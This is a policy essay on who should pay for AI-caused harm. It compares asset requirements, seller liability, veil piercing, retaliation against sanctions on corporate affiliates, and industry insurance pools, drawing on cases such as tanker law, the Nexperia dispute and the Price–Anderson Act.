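The most direct remedy is to bar companies from operating a dangerous system unless they can pay for the harm it might cause. In the example, independent owners will test if 4% of the subsidiary's assets exceeds the $2 million cost of testing, so they need more than $50 million at stake. If a law required $60 million, testing would save them $2.4 million. The parent could still sell the subsidiary, but the new owners would run the tests. A requirement large enough to ensure care may still not compensate victims in full. After a $100 million accident, they would be $40 million short.

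Insurance could meet the requirement, but owners would keep their incentive to test only if testing lowered the premium. For $60 million of cover, the expected claim is $3 million without tests and $0.6 million with them.

American law already has a similar requirement for tanker operators, who must hold certificates showing that they have enough wealth or insurance to pay for a spill. The 1990 law raised the amount from $150 to $1,200 per ton of the ship's registered size, with a minimum of $10 million. Tanker owners warned that many of them could not comply, but Brooks reports that they did.

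Shipowners also found a way to delay the new rules. The old amounts remained in force until the end of 1994, and an owner who changed a ship's operator before then could apply for another three years under the old rules. Applications rose from the usual rate of about 124 a month to 276 in November 1994 and 615 in December. A law for AI should therefore apply to existing developers from a fixed date, however they restructure.

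Spills from American tankers and barges fell after the law passed, from between 2 million and 12 million gallons a year in the 1980s to no more than 1.4 million a year from 1991 to 1996. The higher asset requirement cannot explain the initial fall because it had not yet taken effect. Unlimited liability, stricter inspections and the move to double hulls are more likely causes.

The main drawback of a minimum is that it excludes small companies, including careful ones. B, with $5 million, could not sell its prescription assistant under a $60 million minimum unless it found an insurer. Florida's oil spill law is more flexible. The owner of the oil must pay what the ship's owner cannot, unless the ship's owner meets the state's financial security requirements. A similar AI law could make a parent liable for its subsidiary's unpaid damages unless the subsidiary held enough insurance. This would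 also work against a parent that stayed out of management, because liability would depend on whether the subsidiary could pay.

### Keeping the seller liable

A legislature could instead make liability follow a model when its developer changes hands. Suppose the parent in the example stayed liable for any damages the subsidiary could not pay. If it sold the subsidiary without testing the system, it would expect to lose $4 million covering the shortfall, plus the $1 million the buyer deducted from the price. The parent would test before the sale because testing would cost less.

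Holding the seller liable indefinitely would be unfair, because the new owners could retrain the model or put it to a more dangerous use, and the seller could do nothing about it. The seller should stay liable only for faults the system had when it was sold, and only for a fixed number of years. The buyer would have to keep a copy of the system as it was at the time of sale, so that a court could test it for the fault.

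Existing law on fraudulent transfers addresses some of this restructuring. Larcker and colleagues explain that creditors can pursue a parent that moved assets out of their reach shortly before a bankruptcy, typically within four years. The parent can defend itself by showing that the spun-off company was solvent at the time, and may rely on an outside adviser's opinion. Tronox alleged that its adviser had simply accepted Tronox officers' estimates of the liabilities. AI developers could find this defence even easier to use, because nobody can reliably value harms that a new model has not yet caused. Four years may also be too short, because under the ARCH Act a lawsuit could begin eleven years after a developer released a model's weights.

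### Piercing the veil only for evasion

The third remedy is to disregard the separation between companies only when someone created it to avoid liability. The vetoed California bill SB 1047 took this approach. This remedy does not affect ordinary corporate groups, so it discourages investment less than a rule that makes every parent company liable.

It deters only if courts use it reliably. If separating cost nothing, the parent in the example would gain from it unless the chance of having to pay the shortfall was above 50%. Proving a motive is difficult, and few companies leave a record as revealing as Kerr-McGee's. A law could help by listing warning signs like OFAC's and requiring a company to explain a separation that shows several of them. If P sold B to one of its own directors for a token price a week after learning about the drug error, and kept approving B's releases, P should have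 to show that the sale was genuine.

The law should also specify which companies a court can order to pay. P should pay if it arranged the structure. If P moved $10 million from B to S before the patients sued, S should return that $10 million even if its managers knew nothing about the plan. S should owe nothing more, because it did not design the structure.

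## How sanctions on affiliates provoke retaliation

An affiliate that can neither prevent a failure nor restructure to escape the penalty may retaliate. If it is too weak, a government or another company may retaliate for it. Feuds over izzat normally grow this way, but it is harder to say how often a state's sanctions provoke retaliation. Most of the careful studies are of wars, where researchers can count attacks before and after a punishment. For companies, the best recent examples are a dispute over American export controls and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic.

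### House demolitions during the second Intifada

During the second Intifada, the Palestinian uprising of 2000 to 2005, the Israeli army demolished houses for two main reasons. Punitive demolitions, carried out under British emergency regulations from 1945, destroyed the homes of people suspected or convicted of involvement in attacks. Precautionary demolitions, mostly in the Gaza Strip, created buffer zones and removed cover for snipers, and were unrelated to anything the occupants had done.

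No court can punish a suicide attacker who succeeds, so the army hoped to deter people who cared what would happen to their families. Officials said that some relatives had contacted the army to stop a planned attack and save their house. Levinson's argument predicts this kind of policing, but the stories came from officials defending the policy.

Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor (2015), in *Counter-Suicide-Terrorism*, looked for a wider effect. They counted 150 suicide attackers by month and home district, and compared these counts with the number of punitive demolitions in the same district a month earlier. In their basic model, the expected number of attackers is

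exp(*βH* + *d* + *y*),

where *H* is the number of demolitions in the previous month, *d* captures lasting differences between districts and *y* captures differences between years. They estimated *β* at −0.0607, so each extra demolition multiplied the expected number of attackers by about 0.94. One standard deviation was about two demolitions, which went with 11.7% fewer attackers from an average district.

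Without the adjustment for districts, demolitions were associated with more attackers, because violent districts had more of both. That correlation reflects only where the violence was, though critics of the policy sometimes cite it as proof that demolitions backfire.

The reduction faded after a month, and demolitions in neighbouring districts had no measurable effect. Fear of losing the family home does not easily explain this, since the army was still applying the same policy everywhere. Benmelech and colleagues suggest that attackers may have been short-sighted, or that people who walked past the ruins every day felt humiliated and became passive.

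The study reports the opposite result for precautionary demolitions. An increase of one standard deviation, or about eight houses, was associated with 48.7% more attackers. This estimate is much less reliable, partly because it leaves out Rafah, on the Egyptian border, where the army carried out more than half of these demolitions. With Rafah included, the estimated effect of each demolition is about a third as large and too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The data on precautionary demolitions also cover only 2004 and 2005, when there were 28 attackers.

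Punitive demolitions imposed a collective sanction on the offender's household. Benmelech and colleagues call them selective, because the army chose each house for what someone linked to it had done, but the people who lost their homes were mostly that person's relatives. In *No, Punitive House Demolition Does Not Reduce Suicide Bombing*, Fallah (2023) reports that 47% of the offenders were already dead when the army destroyed their houses, 32% were in prison and 21% were wanted. The 628 houses had 4,073 residents.

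### A disputed deterrent

Fallah argues that the original study mistakenly attributed the effects of other events to demolitions. The study's adjustment for the year does not capture sudden changes within it. In the summer of 2003, for example, Palestinian factions declared a ceasefire. Suicide attacks fell from six in May to one in July, and punitive demolitions fell from 35 to none. Arrests also changed suddenly. After the army entered West Bank cities in the spring of 2002, monthly arrests rose from an average of 180 to 485. They were generally higher in the districts with more demolitions, so arrests may have caused reductions in attacks that the study attributed to demolitions.

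Fallah therefore adjusted for each month instead of each year and added data on arrests. The table shows four of the resulting comparisons. The ranges are approximate 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Analysis | Adjusts for | Period | Change in attackers per demolition | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Year | 2000–2005 | −5.9% | −9.2% to −2.5% |
| Re-analysis | Month | 2000–2005 | −1.9% | −8.6% to +5.3% |
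| Re-analysis | Month, arrests, curfews | May 2002–2005 | −4.6% | −13.8% to +5.6% |
| Re-analysis | Year, arrests, curfews | May 2002–2005 | −3.3% | −7.1% to +0.5% |

The re-analysis provides only weak evidence that demolitions deterred attacks, but it doesn't establish Fallah's conclusion that they had no deterrent effect. All the estimates are still negative, and each range includes both the original 5.9% reduction and a small increase. Arrests were associated with fewer attackers in every version of the analysis that began in May 2002. An arrest takes away the suspect's own ability to attack, whereas a demolition works only if someone else's loss influences him.

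An army committee concluded in 2005 that demolitions did not deter attackers, and the defence minister halted them. The army resumed them in 2014. According to Fallah, Israel's Supreme Court relied partly on an early version of the study by Benmelech and colleagues when it rejected a petition by human rights groups against this. Benmelech and colleagues had also warned that demolitions might increase other kinds of attacks, which their study could not measure. Klor's *Do Israeli Policies Deter Violence?* (2021) described the evidence on such policies as mixed.

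Retaliation needs recruits and public support, so opinion surveys are another way to look for a backlash. *When Deterrence Backfires* (Freedman and Klor, 2022) uses 25 surveys of about 1,200 Palestinians each to test whether demolitions in a district changed support for negotiations with Israel or for Fatah, whose supporters were more moderate than those of other factions.

Punitive demolitions in the previous four weeks made no measurable difference. An increase of one standard deviation in precautionary demolitions reduced support for Fatah by 1.8% and support for negotiations by 1.6%. These changes were small, roughly half a percentage point and one percentage point respectively, but they had not faded after 12 weeks. Freedman and Klor also found more attacks from districts where precautionary demolitions had hardened opinion.

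One of their results doesn't fit this pattern. When they analysed both kinds of demolition together for 2004 and 2005, recent punitive demolitions were also associated with lower support for negotiations, although they found no measurable effect over eight or twelve weeks. People may therefore have resented punitive demolitions too, at least for a while.

Freedman and Klor think Palestinians saw punitive demolitions as aimed at individuals, even though families suffered. For both punitive and precautionary demolitions, the army generally had to give a reason in advance and most owners appealed to the Supreme Court, so neighbours knew why a house was coming down. Palestinians may therefore have reacted differently to the two kinds because of the reasons themselves. Scale may also explain the difference, because the army carried out 1,156 precautionary demolitions in 2004 and only 167 punitive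 ones.

### Shelling in Chechnya

Lyall (2009), in *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, found that Russia's shelling of Chechen villages reduced insurgent attacks. This is evidence against the claim that punishing people regardless of their conduct provokes retaliation.

Lyall studied 159 artillery strikes fired from two Russian bases between 2000 and 2005. One base fired at irregular times and places to disrupt insurgents' movements, and much of the shelling from the other was accidental or done by drunken soldiers. The shells therefore hit villages almost at random. Lyall paired each shelled village with a similar one that had not been shelled, and counted insurgent attacks in the 90 days before and after the strike.

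Attacks fell from an average of 2.11 to 1.50 in the shelled villages and from 2.15 to 2.05 in the others. The fall was 0.51 attacks larger in the shelled villages, or 24% of their earlier average. Attacks did not rise in neighbouring villages, though they would have if the insurgents had simply moved there.

One possible explanation is that shelling disrupted the insurgents' supplies. Another is that villagers blamed the insurgents for endangering them and pressed them to stop, as the theory of collective sanctions would predict. Lyall had no data on individual villagers that could show which was right. The strikes killed at least 265 people. Lyall calls such violence morally abhorrent and rejects any reading of the study as endorsing it.

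Lyall's ninety-day window may also be too short to capture retaliation. *Random or Retributive?* (2016) draws on ethnographic evidence from Chechen villages and describes a much slower response. After random violence, insurgent activity rose in the same area, but not for at least six months. When Russian forces attacked a village in retribution, avengers waited at least nine months and struck elsewhere to protect their own community from another reprisal.

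Lyall did test for a delayed reaction. An insurgent attack was most likely in the first two weeks after a strike and became less likely after that. But the test measured only the time until the first attack, so if a village had one attack in the second week and many more the following year, the test would have missed the later ones. Retaliation can come years later, as in the Punjab feud, where Amar took revenge six years after Pyara's death.

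The Chechen evidence suggests that people too weak to respond at once may wait, and that indiscriminate punishment can look successful in the meantime. It doesn't show that people accept such punishment.

### What these conflicts cannot show about fines

None of these percentages applies to a fine on a parent company. Israeli and Russian forces were fighting people who already regarded them as enemies, and they killed bystanders or destroyed their homes. A company can appeal against a fine, insure against it or recover the money if a court later finds a mistake. Managers who consider retaliating can compare what they would lose with what they would probably gain, which is harder for someone whose house the army has just destroyed.

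The studies also measured attacks and political opinions, whereas a company is more likely to sue, lobby or withhold test records. Even if a measure deterred suicide attacks, that would be little evidence about whether P would order more tests of B's assistant. Freedman and Klor advise caution about applying their results to other conflicts, and fining a software company resembles the conflict they studied much less than another conflict would.

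The lesson about timing does apply here, because it concerns how to look for retaliation. Suppose a regulator penalizes S for B's failure and then sees fewer reported failures across the group for three months. The group may have become safer, or its staff may have stopped reporting problems. To find out which, the regulator would have to follow the group for longer and use evidence the group does not control, such as hospital reports.

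### The Affiliates Rule

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security maintains the Entity List. Exporters need a licence to send certain American goods and technology to the foreign companies and people on it. DLA Piper's *Expansion of end-user controls to cover affiliates* (2025) explains that, beyond the listed company itself, the restrictions used to cover only parts of it that were not "legally distinct", such as branch offices. They therefore did not cover Shanghai Biren Technology's newer subsidiaries.

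On 30 September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security published *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities*, known as the Affiliates Rule, to close this gap. The rule automatically applied the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by one or more listed companies. The bureau was concerned about diversion, in which goods sold to a permitted buyer end up with a forbidden one.

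In June, Kharon had estimated that a rule of this kind would immediately cover thousands of subsidiaries, few of which appeared on any government list. Exporters would have to trace their customers' owners. According to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq, the rule included a 60-day temporary licence and a procedure for affiliates to request an exclusion.

A rule like this has a sensible basis, because a parent can usually order its subsidiary to hand over a chip, which makes the subsidiary a risk even if it has never done so. But the rule applied whether or not the subsidiary had diverted anything or had any use for the technology its parent wanted. If P were a listed foreign company, S would lose access to controlled American technology along with B, even though S only sells bookkeeping software.

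China's commerce ministry responded on 9 October with broad new controls on exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, motors and electronics. They included a similar ownership test, under which the ministry would generally refuse licences to companies at least 50% owned by firms on China's own control lists. Three days later the ministry complained that the American rule had affected thousands of Chinese companies. President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods.

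Trump and President Xi Jinping met in South Korea on 30 October and agreed to a truce. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year from 10 November, and China suspended its October controls for a year. The rule had been in force for about six weeks. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) has since extended the American suspension to 10 January 2027. The notice gives no reason, but it says the bureau will consider public comments on the rule when it drafts future rules, so the rule could return in a different form.

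The rule directly caused the new restrictions on subsidiaries and the work of tracing their owners. It was also part of the bargain in South Korea, since both governments announced its suspension as one of the terms. It is less certain that the rule caused China's rare-earth controls. Ten days is a short time to draft such detailed measures, and China had already restricted some rare earths in April, during an earlier dispute over tariffs. The United States was also about to charge new fees on Chinese ships. The rule may have affected only the timing of measures that China had prepared anyway. The matching 50% test is better evidence of a direct response, although such tests were already common in American sanctions.

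In response to the retaliation, the United States gave up only the extension of Entity List restrictions to listed companies' affiliates, at least for now. The listed companies themselves stayed on the list. Because the extension was meant to stop them from buying through subsidiaries, they can now use subsidiaries that way again.

### The fight over Nexperia

Nexperia, a chipmaker based in Nijmegen, the Netherlands, makes simple components that carmakers use in very large numbers. The United States put its Chinese owner, Wingtech, on the Entity List in December 2024. Because Wingtech owned all of Nexperia, the Affiliates Rule automatically restricted Nexperia too, even though it was not on the list itself.

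On the day the bureau published the rule, the Dutch government used a 1952 law to give itself the power to block or reverse Nexperia's decisions. An Amsterdam court then suspended the chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng, at the request of other Nexperia managers. On 4 October China barred Nexperia's Chinese operations from exporting. Nexperia packaged about 70% of its chips in China, so carmakers soon ran short of them, and Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico.

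Some of the causal links between the American rule and the idle car plant are weak. The Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, said he had intervened because of serious failures in how Zhang ran the company and the risk that Europe would lose its technology and production. He denied that the United States had pressed him to act. Court records show, however, that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace its chief executive to obtain an exemption from the coming rule. The prospect of the rule may therefore have influenced the Dutch government.

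China's export ban was mainly a response to the Dutch intervention, and Chinese officials blamed the Netherlands for the shortage. The American rule added to the pressure on Nexperia, but the Dutch and Chinese governments each made a separate decision before any carmaker ran out of chips.

The dispute continued after the rule's suspension, which also suggests that the rule was not its only cause. After the truce, China began to allow exports for civilian use, and the Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November. But Nexperia's Dutch headquarters had stopped sending silicon wafers to its Chinese plant in October, and the two sides of the company continued to fight over who was in charge. In February 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered an investigation into the company.

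Honda and its workers had nothing to do with Wingtech's listing or how Zhang ran Nexperia. They were affected because China retaliated with the leverage it had, which was control over a component that many foreign factories needed. Retaliation can therefore harm people even further from the original offence than the affiliates the sanction covers.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A government can also pressure a company through its customers. In early 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. American law allows such designations mainly to keep an adversary from sabotaging military systems through a supplier. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions.

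The demands on contractors were unclear at first. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any commercial business with Anthropic. But Anthropic said in March that the formal designation applied only to the use of Claude as a direct part of defence contracts.

Suppose a manufacturer uses Claude both to design parts for a fighter aircraft and to answer questions from customers of its civilian business. The narrower version requires it to remove Claude only from the defence work, while Hegseth's would have required it to stop using Claude altogether or give up its military contracts. His version would also have covered cloud companies that sell computing power to Anthropic and services to the Pentagon. It would have penalised contractors for a dispute they had no part in, whereas the narrower version restricts a product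 where the government sees a danger.

The government's case rests on Anthropic's continuing influence over its models. A supplier that objects to a military use might alter or restrict a model that soldiers depend on, and commanders might not find out until they need the model. Anthropic argues that the government punished it for stating its views on how the military should use AI. If the Pentagon only disliked Anthropic's terms, it could have bought another model without designating the company a risk.

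The courts have reached different conclusions. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under another law. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The decisions concern separate designations, so the later one did not simply reverse the earlier one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

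The disagreement is largely about why the government singled out Anthropic. Any developer that updates its models could in principle alter them, so that ability alone cannot explain why Anthropic was a greater risk than its competitors. The government can answer that a supplier which has objected to certain uses is more likely to interfere with them. But if objecting is enough to make a supplier a risk, other developers have a reason to keep quiet about their own concerns, including whether a model is safe for a particular task.

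Contractors responded differently from China. Lockheed Martin said it would follow the government's direction and did not depend on any single supplier of AI models. A company that can easily switch to another model has little reason to oppose its largest customer. Microsoft, which sells to the Pentagon and had built Claude into some of its products, filed a brief in support of Anthropic.

In the California court's view, the government was the one retaliating. A sanction on affiliates can start a conflict or be used in one that has already begun. In the second case, affiliates cannot protect themselves by behaving well, because their behaviour was not the reason for the sanction.

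### When affiliates and their protectors strike back

A protector such as a home government is more likely to retaliate when a sanction covers more of the companies it cares about. Let *W* be the loss that the sanction would cause them, *t* the chance that retaliation gets the sanction lifted, and *z* the cost of retaliating. On a narrow financial calculation, retaliation is worthwhile if

*tW* > *z*.

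Suppose A has its headquarters abroad, and a regulator bans its base model because of the drug error, which costs A $100 million. A's home government could retaliate by restricting exports of a component that the regulator's country needs. This would cost its own exporters $300 million and have a 50% chance of ending the ban, saving A $50 million on average, so the government does not retaliate. If the regulator also bans every other product of A's corporate group, and the total loss rises to $1 billion, retaliation would save the group $500 million on average, which is more than the $300 million it would cost exporters.

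Extending the ban to affiliates has then made the original ban on the faulty model harder to keep. If the foreign government gets both lifted, the model goes back on sale. The United States avoided this outcome in its truce with China by suspending only the extension to affiliates and keeping the original listings.

Giving the sanctioned side a way to end the sanction can prevent the conflict. If A can repair the model for $40 million, and the regulator will then lift every restriction, A's side need lose no more than $40 million plus the sales it misses during the repair. Retaliating would cost it $300 million, far more than it would save. But the option has to be open to the party that can make the required change. Nexperia could request an exclusion from the Affiliates Rule, but it could not make Wingtech sell its shares.

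A must also believe that the regulator would lift the restrictions after a repair. If A regards the regulator as hostile and sees only a 10% chance of this, it expects to lose $900 million even if it fixes the model, and its government again has a reason to retaliate. Publishing the repair test in advance would also make A more confident that the restrictions would end, as would letting a court enforce the result.

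Linking the sanction to the affiliate's own conduct helps for a different reason. R may accept a restriction on its prescription checker if a test shows that the product misses the same drug combination, because R sells the product and can repair it. S has no such reason to accept a ban. The surveys of Palestinians offer some support for this distinction, since opinion hardened more clearly after demolitions that had nothing to do with anyone in the house. But the other demolitions were linked to a relative's conduct, so the surveys don't show how people react when a sanction falls only on those at fault.

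The calculation leaves out pride and reputation. A government may lose more by retaliating than it can recover, to discourage further sanctions or avoid looking weak at home. That motive is close to izzat, or honour, and it makes a public threat riskier than a private request. It may also help explain why China answered a rule about subsidiaries with controls that affected manufacturers worldwide.

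Retaliation is a poor measure of injustice, however. Chechen villagers had good reason to resent the shelling but little power to respond, while a powerful government can retaliate to protect a company that deserves its penalty. A regulator that backs down whenever retaliation is likely will mainly penalize affiliates without powerful defenders. It can reduce this bias by deciding which companies to sanction based on evidence of fault and control, before considering where they are headquartered.

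## Spreading the cost through insurance pools and industry bodies

Companies that would fight a penalty for someone else's accident pay insurance premiums every year, even though much of that money compensates people harmed by other companies. Paying a premium doesn't imply that a company did anything wrong. The company knows the amount in advance, and it pays because its own work is risky, not because of who owns it. A pool of AI developers would therefore have no reason to charge S, which only sells bookkeeping software. But the pool could charge a developer that had no part in the failed model, which the Future of Life Institute's templates would not allow.

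Spreading a loss across a pool makes victims more likely to be compensated, but it can also weaken each member's reason to be careful. How careful members remain depends largely on how the pool sets its charges and what they can find out about one another.

### How American reactor owners insure one another

When the US Congress passed the Price–Anderson Act in 1957, the general view was that no company would build commercial reactors without a limit on its liability. Under the current rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), a reactor's owner must accept all liability for nuclear damage to the public. After a severe release, the owner must also give up most of its legal defences, so victims don't have to prove whether the owner or a parts supplier was at fault.

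Each US nuclear plant site has $500 million of liability insurance, the most that insurers will sell. The average premium for a site with one reactor is about $1.1 million a year, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. If the damage exceeds $500 million, the owners of all large reactors share the rest equally, up to $158 million per reactor, whoever caused the accident. The 95 reactors in the scheme add about $15 billion of coverage. A 5% surcharge can raise the limit to $165.9 million per reactor and total coverage, including the site's own insurance, to about $16.3 billion.

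The Act caps the industry's liability there. Congress would have to decide whether to provide more, and the Act does not specify where the money would come from. Owners must pay at most $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so collecting the full charge could take almost seven years.

Suppose an accident at a site with one reactor causes $5 billion of damage. The site's insurance pays the first $500 million. The remaining $4.5 billion is split equally among 95 reactors, so their owners owe about $47.4 million per reactor, which they can pay over two years. The owner of the failed reactor pays the same amount per reactor as everyone else, so the charge gives it very little reason to prevent an accident, though it has other reasons, including the loss of its reactor.

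Critics call the cap a subsidy because the industry does not pay the full cost of the worst accidents. The 2011 Fukushima disaster involved three reactors and caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. For a similar accident in the United States, the charge would apply three times, and the industry would owe at most $47.8 billion. Supporters reply that victims have a secure source of money that they might not have under ordinary law.

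No accident has yet cost more than a site's own insurance could pay. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. The charge on other owners has therefore never applied, and nobody knows how many of them would contest it.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

Three Mile Island gave reactor owners a stronger reason than the charge to worry about one another. Regulators and the public turned against the whole industry, including plants that had never had a serious accident. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how the owners realised that an accident at any plant could ruin them all. They created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to raise standards everywhere.

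*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) explains that the institute inspects plants, gives their operators report cards and recommendations, and spreads good practice. It relies mostly on peer pressure, but in one case it leaked damaging information about a plant owner to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to force out the owner's chief executive and chief operating officer.

The institute's inspections also affect the cost of insurance. The commission requires owners to carry at least $1.06 billion of property insurance for each site, to pay for cleaning up the plant after an accident. Only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual owned by its policyholders, sells this insurance. It insures only members of the institute and considers the inspections when it sets premiums. An owner that left the institute would therefore lose the insurance that the commission requires.

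The shared charge had not produced any of this on its own. Congress added it in 1975, but Trout notes that the owners formed neither a mutual nor an effective inspection body until after Three Mile Island in 1979. Four years is a short time, but the small sums at stake also help explain the delay. If each reactor today had a 1-in-10,000 chance a year of an accident that triggered the full $158 million charge, the owner of a single reactor who halved this risk at someone else's plant would save about $7,900 a year on average, which would not cover one inspector's salary.

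Suppose that such an accident would also cost every other owner $2 billion per reactor, because regulators would close plants across the country. Halving the risk at one plant would then save the owners of the other 94 reactors a total of about $10 million a year. An owner with one reactor would save only about $108,000 of this, but together the owners could easily afford an inspection body.

A shared reputation can also lead companies to hide problems. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging evidence about both companies began to emerge. Other plant owners pressed for a settlement, and the case ended abruptly.

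Trout considers the institute an unusually effective case of self-regulation that substantially raised safety across the industry. Its contribution is hard to measure because plant owners cannot easily stay outside it, which leaves no group of non-members for comparison, and because the government also tightened its own regulation after the accident. The absence of another meltdown is not strong evidence either. If 95 reactors each had a 1-in-10,000 chance of a meltdown every year, there would be a 65% chance of no meltdowns in 46 years even if safety had not improved.

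### Responsible Care

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. The American chemical industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme whose members promised to follow codes on safety, health and pollution. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), by Andrew King and Michael Lenox, found that members improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-members.

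Members faced no explicit penalty for ignoring the codes, so joining may have appealed to companies with poor records, which gained the programme's good name whether or not they changed anything. In the nuclear industry, by contrast, the institute's engineers inspected each plant, a bad result could raise the owner's premiums, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could revoke the owner's licence. The chemical industry also had far more companies, selling many different products, so each could hope that the public would not blame it for the next accident.

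This comparison is loose because King and Lenox studied pollution, while the nuclear institute was mainly concerned with accidents. But both industries had suffered a disaster that damaged every company's reputation, and only the nuclear industry backed its standards with inspections and penalties.

AI developers' latest joint commitments look more like Responsible Care. On 29 September 2026 President Trump announced a voluntary accord in which leading companies promised strong internal controls, independent audits and board supervision. He praised their "tremendous self-policing". Steinbock (2026) objects in *Why the Trump Cabinet Opted for Existential AI Risks* that the accord has no effective enforcement. The audits could still be useful if an insurer or regulator made a bad result expensive.

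### What insurers cover and exclude

Many insurers are trying to avoid AI risks. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the risk from AI agents still falls under ordinary business policies that don't mention AI. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies, and several large insurers have written their own. Regulators have approved more than 80% of the exclusion forms so far.

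A few specialist insurers sell policies for AI failures, with limits of up to $50 million. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Some insurers advertise cover for models whose performance declines over time, and others for false answers or deepfake fraud. The comparison relies mainly on insurers' public statements, and actual policies may cover less.

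The largest of these policies would be just enough to cover the $50 million of injuries in the hospital case. But B's insurer might refuse to pay if the drug error came from A's base model. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude such failures for now, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have more than 80% of the business market for access to general-purpose models, so one fault could lead to claims from many customers at once. They also warn that, without proper logs, it is often impossible to tell whether the base model or the customer's own changes caused a loss. D's patients might have to wait while A, B and the insurer argued about the cause.

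### Proposals for a developers' pool

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if a leading AI developer causes a catastrophe and can't pay for all the damage, the other leading developers should cover the shortfall, in shares that reflect how risky each of them is. The proposal copies the American system in which insurers pay the claims of an insurer that has failed. Friedman expects developers to respond by monitoring one another, sharing safety tools and perhaps forming mutual insurers, as many large American law firms have done.

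In the main version, other developers pay only after the developer at fault has nothing left, so it can't pass on a loss it could have paid itself. Friedman also considers charging the others earlier, to save a developer that might be close to a safety breakthrough, and making that developer repay them over time. This seems risky because every developer would then have a reason to present itself as indispensable.

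Trout would instead require only the few developers at the frontier to buy insurance before an accident, with perhaps $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes. Trout works for a company that insures AI, and reports from conversations with insurers that a few hundred million dollars of cover might cost 6–10% of the policy limit. Cover for a reactor site costs about 0.2%. Insurers would probably not offer much more than $500 million.

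The developers would therefore probably have to form a mutual insurer. If they did not, the government could force insurers to provide the cover jointly. Trout would not allow a developer to meet the requirement through a "pure captive", an insurer that the developer owns and that covers no one else, because the risk would stay inside the same company.

Trout and Friedman disagree about whether a charge after the accident is enough. Reactor owners ignored the prospect of such a charge until Three Mile Island, and Trout thinks AI developers might do the same. An annual premium is harder to ignore, particularly if it goes up after a bad inspection. Friedman's proposal to charge after the accident is easier to start, because nobody has to calculate a premium for a catastrophe that has never happened.

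Other proposals would bring in money from outside the industry. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests combining a developers' mutual with government support and catastrophe bonds. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) also recommends these bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose money if a specified disaster happens. The buyers are as uninvolved as S, but they chose the risk and are paid to take it. *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* proposes a federal scheme similar to Price–Anderson. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) also calls for policymakers to help build an AI insurance market, mainly so that businesses adopt AI faster.

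### Ten developers and a $1 billion loss

Suppose ten developers share any $1 billion loss that one of them causes. Nine are careful, each with a 1% chance of causing such a loss in a given year. The tenth, Company T, has a 6% chance, which it could cut to 1% by spending $20 million a year on tests. The tests would prevent $50 million of expected harm a year, so they are worth running.

If the ten developers share each loss equally, each pays $100 million per loss. Together they cause an average of 0.15 losses a year, so T expects to pay $15 million a year. If T ran the tests, the average would fall to 0.10 losses and T's expected payment to $10 million. T would save only $5 million a year, so it skips the tests.

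Now suppose the pool charges each developer in proportion to its chance of causing a loss. T accounts for 6 of the 15 percentage points of annual risk, so it pays $400 million of any loss, and the others pay about $67 million each. T's expected payment is $60 million a year. Running the tests would reduce its share to one tenth and its expected payment to $10 million a year. T therefore runs the tests, because it keeps the full $50 million saving.

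This works for any number of developers. Let *q* be one developer's chance of causing a loss, *Q* the sum of everyone's chances and *L* the size of the loss. The developer's share is *q*/*Q* and the pool's expected loss is *QL*, so the developer expects to pay

(*q*/*Q*) × *QL* = *qL*.

If ratings are accurate, each developer's expected payment equals the average harm it causes, even though most of the losses it helps pay for are other developers' fault.

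But accurate ratings also remove the other nine developers' financial reason to police T. Each expects to pay $10 million a year whether or not T runs the tests, because a safer T pays a smaller share of everyone else's losses. Under equal shares, T's tests would save each of them $5 million, or $45 million in total, so they could pay for the tests and still save money, if they could agree to.

The table adds two other rules. Under one, shares depend on size and T's share is always 30%. Under the other, the developer at fault pays first, up to its assets of $600 million, and the other nine split the rest.

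| Rule | T pays if it causes the loss | Each other developer pays | T saves per year by testing | Each other developer saves per year if T tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $100 million | $100 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| Accurate risk rating | $400 million | $67 million | $50 million | Nothing |
| Rating by size | $300 million | $78 million | $15 million | $3.9 million |
| Developer at fault pays first | $600 million | $44 million | $30 million | $2.2 million |

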